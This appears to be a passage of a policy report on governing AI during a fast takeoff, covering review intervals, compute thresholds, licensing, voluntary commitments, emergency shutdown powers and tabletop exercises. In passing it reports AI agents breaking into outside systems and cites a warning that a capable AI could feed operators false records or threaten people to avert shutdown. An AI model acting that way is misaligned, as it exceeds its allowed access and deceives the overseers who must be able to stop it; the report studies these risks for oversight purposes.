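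Even a smaller delay would give the company a strong reason to keep improving the model it has, so that it never has a "new" one. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February and connects to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to trigger a new assessment. Companies also copy internal models and adapt each copy to a different job, so officials may struggle to identify which system they approved.

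Continuous supervision avoids some of this because examiners can test whatever is running that week. The same paper contrasts AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. A third approach limits how much capability may grow between reviews. The next table measures progress in days at today's pace.

| Form of control | Progress between checks at today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
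|---|---|---|
| Review every 90 days | 90 days' worth | 900 days' worth |
| Resident examiners who test every week | 7 days' worth | 70 days' worth |
| Review every 90 days, with growth capped at 90 days' worth between reviews | 90 days' worth | 90 days' worth, reached after 9 days |

Only the cap keeps the amount of unreviewed progress the same when the pace rises. At ten times today's pace, the developer would reach the cap in nine days and then have to wait for a review.

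A cap on the rate of progress would be hard to enforce because progress is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With that much uncertainty, a company accused of moving at twice the permitted rate could reasonably claim to be within it. The SAFE AI Act draft would also allow limits on inputs, such as compute, which officials could measure more easily. But better software gets more capability out of the same inputs, so regulators would have to keep tightening those limits.

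Resident examiners have a different weakness, which is that they can know about a problem and still act too late. The Federal Reserve's supervisors knew about serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but they were still preparing an informal enforcement action when the bank failed. Early knowledge would be of little use unless an examiner inside an AI company had the authority to stop work and superiors willing to support the decision.

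### Models that fall below the compute threshold

Many of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When lawmakers chose that threshold, it was a convenient way to identify the most capable models without testing every model.

The 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 may no longer capture the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. If he counted compute as the law does, those models are not "frontier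 models" in California, and SB 53's rules on internal use don't apply to them. A company can still be a regulated developer because of one larger model, but its duties to assess internal use cover only its frontier models.

The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds.

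Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while, and thresholds fail fastest during a software-driven takeoff, when regulators would need them most. If all the software gains in the growth model went into training efficiency, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the moment of full automation would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after nine and a half months. It would drop below the European threshold after about 11 months and need only 2.7 × 10^23 operations after 17.

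Legislators could let an agency lower a law's compute threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold by rule, so that the law covers fewer models, but not lower it.

Lawmakers could also regulate developers instead of individual models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this approach because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, which makes a single model a poor target. A rule could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, including its internal systems of any size. SB 53 partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A spending rule would still miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, but that company would also have fewer chips to run AI researchers.

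### Objections to licensing

Under a licensing law, officials must approve or refuse each model, and nobody has a reliable way to make that decision for advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. Weak tests are tolerable under reporting rules, which only produce information, but they leave a licensing agency to approve systems it doesn't understand or refuse all of them. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a House draft from earlier in 2026 that relies on disclosure and independent verification instead of government approval. Supporters of licensing reply that the company should have to prove its model safe, as drug makers do, and that a deadline such as Kelly's six months would force agencies to produce a first set of standards. That reply is stronger for internal deployment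 than for release, because a mistaken refusal would leave the company using its last approved model for research while customers kept using the products they already had.

The companies might also capture the regulator, since they have far more money than any agency and few people know the subject well. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California agency that receives reports under SB 53. These moves reflect the small pool of experts and don't suggest misconduct. Kornbluh would limit capture by writing specific duties into the statute, giving the agency its own source of funds and letting citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the verification itself until a competent private market exists, and to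 keep the power to act when private auditors fail. These safeguards would help if the agency were weak, but would do less if the president did not want the rules enforced, because the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, as Kornbluh notes.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to object to release licences. They cannot recall a published model, so a cautious agency might refuse them first. They also release what they build, while a company that keeps its best model secret never has to apply. A release licence could therefore burden the more open developers without covering the most dangerous internal work. A licence for internal deployment at the largest companies would avoid most of these problems, but it would not stop people from downloading foreign models, which is one reason Narayanan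 and Kapoor prefer resilience.

Finally, the agency may be too slow. Kornbluh puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement would restrain companies only as far as CAISI's staff could keep up.

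A larger budget would help the agency, but the rule for what happens when it misses a review deadline matters just as much. If the developer may proceed, progress at ten times today's pace would make most reviews a formality. If the developer has to wait, useful systems would sit idle, and the company would press politicians to overrule the agency, especially if a foreign rival was still advancing. Kornbluh suggests default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline for writing its own, which would at least keep companies from going unregulated in the meantime.

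## How developers behave before rules take effect

If managers expect a bill to pass, it can change what their company does long before it becomes law. They may add safeguards to try to keep it from passing, or hurry to finish the work it would forbid. Either can happen even when the legislature is slow.

### The theory of regulatory threat

Economists developed the theory for pollution. In a model by Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, the legislature imposes a rule with probability p. If the rule would cost the firm C, the firm will accept any agreement whose cost V satisfies

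V ≤ p × C

A firm that sees a 20% chance of a law costing it $500 million would spend up to $100 million, the law's expected cost, on voluntary measures to avert it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, find that when a regulator deals with a single firm, some voluntary agreement always benefits both. The firm generally does more as the law becomes more likely. With several firms, each would prefer the others to pay for averting the law, which makes an agreement less likely.

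*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) adds the public to the model. Firms first choose how much to clean up. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If organising costs too much, the firms face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, the firms may also do nothing, because deterring a campaign would cost them too much. In between, they clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers.

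That level may be well below what would be best for society, but Maxwell and colleagues find that under certain conditions both sides still end up better off than if they had fought over a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reaches a similarly favourable result even when polluters' lobbying helps determine how likely the law is.

Experiments suggest that a modest effort by companies can be enough to avert a law. According to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly weak voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

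The threat of a law can also produce real improvements. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it, and Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. But the public could check companies' progress because a federal law had made them publish their releases from 1987 on. Nobody outside an AI developer has comparable figures for its internal research.

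Maxwell and colleagues also assume that a firm cannot reverse its voluntary measures, for example because it has built them into its factory, but an AI company can quickly rewrite a safety policy. They do not account for time, which matters most in a takeoff. If s is the chance that the law will apply before the important decisions have been made, the firm's limit becomes p × s × C. (The chance q that a court can still collect damages plays the same role in the theory of liability.) The table applies this formula to the $500 million law, with invented probabilities.

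| Chance that the law passes (p) | Certain to arrive in time | 50% chance of arriving in time | 10% chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| 60% | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |

If developers believe a law will probably come too late, an election that tripled its chance of passing would not make up for that. A fast takeoff weakens the threat of existing government powers much less, because officials could use them within days or weeks.

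### An experiment with managers

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of how managers respond to possible AI rules, though it is now seven years old. It surveyed more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. All of them read an introduction to AI in business. Randomly chosen groups then each read about one of four things: a proposed federal law on algorithms, the approach of their own industry's regulator, existing law such as tort and civil rights law, or California's upcoming privacy act.

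The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, up to a maximum of ten. Those who had read about the proposed federal law named about 16% fewer. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports an average of about 3.4 processes, so the difference is roughly half a process. The managers who had read about the law also gave three percentage points more of a hypothetical AI budget to developing strategy, which received about 15% on average, and less to training staff and buying AI products. All four treatment groups rated safety as more important than the control group did.

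The prospect of a rule made managers more cautious, but they were reporting intentions just after reading a short text, and most of them would have been buying AI rather than building it. A retailer loses little by using AI in one fewer process, while a developer that slows its research may lose its lead. The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years, although the final version of the paper, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues), was published in 2024. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, tests a different question, whether middle managers hold back the adoption of AI. There are too few leading developers for an experiment of this kind, so the evidence about them has to come from their conduct.

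### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more followed in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products before release, guard against insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

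Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. That fits the theory, since voters cannot see how well a company guards its weights. The low scores may also be partly due to the method, because a company with excellent but secret security would score zero.

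At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each agreed to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By late 2025, 12 companies had published one. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored them between 8% and 35%. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether the companies follow them.

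Kornbluh, who wants binding rules, considers this experiment in self-regulation a failure, citing incidents such as a security firm's AI agents getting into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Such incidents are evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't show how the companies would have behaved without the promises.

The frameworks influenced the law. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require large developers to have one, so legislators largely asked for something the leading companies had already written. SB 53 also makes a large developer follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company may change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, those 30 days would bring as much progress as 300 days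 do now.

### Anthropic's weakened pause promise

Anthropic made the best-known pause promise in its 2023 policy, which said the company would stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that the standard no longer covered some employees with access to the company's systems.

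In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense to commit unilaterally while competitors raced ahead.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. A promise the company no longer intends to keep also misleads everyone who relies on it. The new policy added regular public risk reports, which outsiders such as METR have reviewed. But the old promise mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy allows the company to continue.

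OpenAI had already made its policy more flexible in April 2025. Its framework now allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, after confirming that this has happened and saying so publicly. Its training pauses in 2026 suggest that a company may stop training without having firmly committed to do so, but that it can also resume on its own terms.

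### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement at the White House, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and a day before the Senate hearing on it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX.

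In the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, major AI developers promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and that the staff in charge should have enough authority to prevent hacking. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this. None of the reported commitments names a capability at which a company would have to stop.

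Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball notes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises.

The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but the threat of legislation was weak. Trump opposed federal legislation, and on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The theory predicts modest promises when the threat is weak.

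The audits soon attracted criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair when the audited company chooses its auditor.

The accord contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

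| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check compliance | January 2027 |

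Stan adds that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These controls are a response to the summer's break-ins, but like OpenAI's own monitors, they would miss automated research that staff had approved.

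The companies accepted these dates a month after the midterm elections and a day after members of Congress released the draft SAFE AI Act. A stronger threat of legislation may have made them more willing to accept dates, but the task force might have set them anyway. If the accord was meant to forestall a law, it had not worked by early December. It was also slow for a voluntary measure. The minimum standards are due 194 days (almost 28 weeks) after the Hugging Face disclosure, whereas the point of no return in the worked example came after 26 weeks.

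### Rushing, lobbying and concealment

Expecting a rule can also make people behave worse. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied forest owners in North Carolina, who could lose the right to cut their trees if a protected woodpecker moved in. Owners with woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, so that the birds would have nowhere to nest.

AI laws can create a similar incentive. The EU's AI Act gave general-purpose models already on the market by 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply. This rewarded companies for releasing early, but the reward cannot have been decisive for all of them, since OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so a developer that feared limits on automated research would have a reason to automate as much research as it could in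 that time. Legislators can weaken this incentive by applying a rule to existing systems from the day it takes effect.

A firm can also spend money to make the law less likely. In the earlier example, the firm would spend up to $100 million on voluntary measures to avert the law. If $20 million of lobbying cuts the chance of the law from 20% to 10%, the firm's expected cost falls by $50 million, which more than covers the lobbying. The firm will then spend at most $50 million on voluntary measures, so lobbying also reduces its reason to take care.

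AI companies have a particular interest in pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state rules if they voluntarily share their models with the federal government. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill, as K-12 Dive reported. Developers were not united on the moratorium, which Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed.

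Concealment is the most dangerous of these responses in a fast takeoff. A visible incident makes a law more likely, so a firm can make one less likely either by preventing incidents or by hiding them. It is hard to tell how often companies hide them. Google confirmed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked, but it may have had other reasons for waiting. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face breach, which would be neglect rather than concealment.

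Rules already in force can have the opposite effect. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks, and Kornbluh notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Such a general warning protects the company from angry shareholders but gives a regulator little to act on.

### If-then commitments in a fast takeoff

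An if-then commitment, such as Anthropic's original pause promise, is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. These commitments look well suited to a fast takeoff because they need no new government decision. A developer that ran the right test every week, and had staff with authority to stop the work, could halt less than two weeks after the first sign. In the worked example, an agency with an existing power needed 18 weeks, or nine if developers had to report.

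Tests at fixed intervals have the same weakness as 90-day reviews. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, had grown fourfold. In the growth model used earlier, a fourfold gain from software alone takes about eight months from the start of full automation and three and a half weeks at the tenfold pace, so the tests would become more frequent as progress sped up.

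But the company usually decides whether it has reached its own trigger. The evidence may be ambiguous, as it was for Anthropic's July models, and concluding that the trigger has been met is expensive for the company. A company can also rewrite a trigger when it is close to reaching it.

Competition also makes it harder for a company to pause alone, because the faster progress is, the more ground it loses to its rivals. A promise that binds only if rivals make the same one avoids this, but each company then has to know what the others are doing inside their laboratories. Maxwell and colleagues favour letting an industry coordinate its voluntary measures, which would also reduce free-riding. But the experiments on voluntary programmes suggest that an industry-wide promise is the kind most likely to persuade people that they don't need a law.

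The threat of a law also stops giving a company a reason to keep its promise once the company expects takeoff to be over before any rule takes effect. It may still keep its word because its leaders fear an accident, or because employees would leave if it didn't. Those reasons can be strong, and OpenAI halted a model's release in September 2026 after worrying test results, though no law required it to. They are weaker if the leaders think their own system is safe and a rival's would not be.

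A penalty fixed beforehand could make such promises more reliable. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) studies farm runoff pollution, which officials cannot easily trace to its source. Farmers act voluntarily at first, but officials impose a tax if water quality misses a target set in advance. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

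An AI law could work the same way, letting companies choose their safeguards but automatically ordering a halt if a model passed a stated test without those safeguards in place. Legislators would not have to decide anything during the takeoff, and the company could not avoid the halt by rewriting its policy. Somebody outside the company would still have to see the test results and be able to enforce the halt within days.

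## Standing institutions, emergency powers and what exercises show

To enforce such a halt within days, an agency would need legal authority to order it, because otherwise it could only pass on a warning. It would need access to the developer's internal systems, so that it doesn't have to wait for somebody to report the problem, and staff who understand what they find there. It would also need a rehearsed procedure and a trigger that officials had agreed on in advance, so that they don't spend the first week arguing about whether there is an emergency.

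### Testing institutes in the United States and Britain

The American testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, is a unit of the Commerce Department. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Kornbluh describes this testing as secret and voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

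Its budget of about $10 million a year would not pay for much of a presence inside companies. Keeping one examiner on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering five leading developers would take 25. At an assumed cost of $250,000 each a year, they would use nearly two-thirds of the budget, and AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than that.

In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Reporting directly to the White House could save time in an emergency, but it could also make it easier to suppress an unwelcome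 test result. An administration can reorganise the centre at will unless a law establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would do this and authorise the centre's funding.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models by agreement with developers. It is a research body inside a government department and has no power to halt a model. Testing also carries risks, and Chan and colleagues cite the institute's August 2026 incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its cyber tests.

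### Inspectors who work on site

Chan and colleagues suggest embedding overseers in some AI companies, and point to American nuclear inspectors and bank examiners as models.

| Body | Access to companies | Can it order a halt? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | By agreement | No | Taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | Taxpayers |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Resident inspectors at every nuclear plant | Yes, with immediate effect | Mostly the industry, through fees |
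| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Resident examiners at the largest banks | Yes, with immediate effect | Banks, through fees |

The NRC can act within days. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down a week after hearing that operators were sleeping in the control room. The operators had been doing this for at least five months, even though the NRC had inspectors at the plant. Inspectors with access can still miss a problem, so an agency also needs workers at the plants it regulates who are willing to talk.

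An agency may also hesitate to act. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The Federal Reserve's supervisors were similarly slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank.

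AI examiners would have a harder job than either group. Nuclear inspectors work from decades of experience with a few reactor designs, while an AI developer's internal systems may change every week.

### Three proposals for emergency orders

The federal government has already taken AI models out of use within days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after Fable 5's launch. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign nationals. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

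The bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put forward in July would create an emergency power specifically for AI. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Developers of the most powerful models would have to keep a working off switch. A company without one would risk fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order would risk up to $20 million a day.

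In the growth model used earlier, about eight weeks remain once progress has sped up tenfold. Disobeying an order for eight weeks would cost at most $1.1 billion, less than 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Kornbluh gives for Anthropic's stock market listing. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead in that time might decide to disobey and pay.

The department could not use its power immediately, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Congress told CISA in March 2022 to write a rule on reporting cyberattacks, and the agency had not finished it three and a half years later.

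California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 propose that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

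Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to show that they can shut down their large systems. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which could reveal a takeoff that was doing no visible harm. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

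California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a few months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A law with an urgency clause could take effect at once, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Anthropic's draft bill would make a halt harder to order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would assess each company periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model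 evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

The draft would bar any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model, which would probably rule out a repeat of the June order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that. But the worry about such orders is reasonable, since Politico reported that officials settled the June controls in a hurried series of phone calls with the company's executives.

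The table estimates how long each proposal would need between the alarm and the order. It assumes a company takes one day to refuse to act, the Commerce Department three days to prepare its case, and a judge one day to rule.

| Proposal | When the clock starts | If everyone acts at once | If everyone takes the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill | The department learns of the danger | A few hours | No fixed limit |
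| California's recommendations | The company discovers an incident | A few hours | About 3 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators complete an assessment | 1–2 days | About a week |

All three could in principle produce an order within a week, compared with the two weeks that the worked example allows for a decision. Most of the delay would come before that week begins. If evaluators began an assessment every 13 weeks and took two weeks over each, Anthropic's procedure would take an average of between nine and ten weeks from the first sign to an order. Automated research that a company's own staff had approved might never meet the draft's definition of a risk, because the model would not be evading anyone's controls.

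A shutdown order also works only if someone can carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. They describe a firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in a rented data centre. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted version, so ordering the developer to switch it off would not stop it. They also warn that a capable AI system could feed its operators false records, or persuade or threaten the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

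### Rules that need no fresh decision

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by writing a rule that takes effect automatically. Nuclear reactors have a mechanical equivalent, and those running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake hit Japan in March 2011. The accident happened because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, a danger the shutdown could not deal with.

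Since 1991, American banking law has generally required regulators to close a bank, or put it under an outside manager, within 90 days of its capital falling below about 2% of its assets. The rule makes it harder for officials to delay in the hope that a failing bank will recover. A government that copied the idea for AI would need a measure that gives earlier warning than bank capital does, such as the share of research that AI does.

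Such a trigger could save several weeks. In the worked example, the response takes nine weeks when an agency can order a halt and developers must report. An automatic rule tied to a number would cut that to five by removing the two weeks for attribution and the two for the decision. Only eight weeks are left once the pace has risen tenfold, so the automatic rule would act in time and the agency would not.

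But the company would have a strong reason to manipulate the number. If the rule counted research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, the company could lower the count by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Inspectors would therefore have to check how the company does its research as well as the figure it reports.

Default rules address a different delay, an agency's failure to write the detailed rules that a law requires. Kornbluh's proposed defaults for AI follow the example of American hazardous waste law. In 1984, after years of delay by the Environmental Protection Agency, Congress set deadlines for the agency to publish treatment standards for different groups of waste. The deadline for the last group was 8 May 1990, and if the agency missed it, all land disposal of that waste would be banned. The threat of a ban gave the companies that produced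 the waste a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency met the deadline.

An AI law could give CISA six months to decide which models the law covers. If CISA missed the deadline, the law would cover every model that the largest developers trained or used, so companies would lose the benefit they usually get from delay. The agency might still rush out a weak rule to meet the deadline, and legislators would have to choose the default before they knew much about the systems it would govern.

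### What tabletop exercises have found

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments maintain emergency plans for extreme AI progress and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Some organisations already run tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers in a fictional crisis.

RAND's Infinite Potential series simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on a crisis. In each scenario, according to RAND, AI developments have caused an acute threat to national or economic security. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders as players. Each session lasts two hours, and the total is more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

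The published reports draw on far fewer sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring how AI capabilities spread, strengthening biological early warning and expanding intelligence work, along with playbooks for using these capabilities. These would all take time to build, so an exercise held during a takeoff would come too late to help much.

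RAND reported on a "cyber surprise" scenario in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House's first reported response to the break-in was only to monitor it. An exercise can prepare the people who take part, but it doesn't give the government new powers or guarantee that those people will be in charge when an incident occurs.

Senior European officials have also practised responding to crises that involve AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

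Two other exercises let the players influence how AI develops. The AI Futures Project ran its exercise about 25 times while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of a fast takeoff. Players took the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. In Intelligence Rising, which began at Cambridge, teams lead countries and technology companies through an AI race. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 of its games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In those games, international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game's course.

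These exercises are useful for suggesting what might go wrong, but they are weak evidence of what would happen. The designers choose how fast AI improves, so an exercise that ends in a fast takeoff isn't evidence that one is likely. The players also know a crisis is coming and have nothing to lose if they shut down an imaginary company. A two-hour meeting leaves out the days real officials would spend finding a lawyer or waiting for a company to return a call.

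Repeating an exercise helps only a little. If half of all possible groups would choose a shutdown, four randomly chosen groups would all choose it 1 time in 16. Groups drawn from the same professional circles are likely to be more alike than randomly chosen ones, which makes a unanimous result more likely.

A live drill can measure things that a discussion cannot. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities about every two years. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that companies follow a tabletop exercise with a live drill where feasible, and record who can disable a system, how long it takes and what else stops working. Regulators could require developers to do this with an observer present, so that the time needed to enforce a halt is measured rather than guessed.

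### False alarms, vague triggers and abuse

Officials will sometimes stop a system that is safe. Suppose they check five developers every week and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, which would produce 2.6 false alarms a year. If a real emergency occurred once in ten years, only about one alarm in 27 would be real, and officials might start to ignore them. But if each alarm stopped one company's work for three days, false alarms would take up only about 0.4% of the five companies' combined time. Officials would need much better evidence for a long halt, but they can check often without disrupting much work if the first halt is short and ends automatically unless somebody finds a reason to extend it.

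The proposals are also unclear about when officials may act. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. It suggests that companies define observable signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment or showing unexpected autonomy in research. Anthropic's draft contains numbers, but they describe harm that has not happened yet, so the government would have to prove a forecast in court. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration rarely used its emergency power because the evidence was hard to assemble, and the same could happen with AI.

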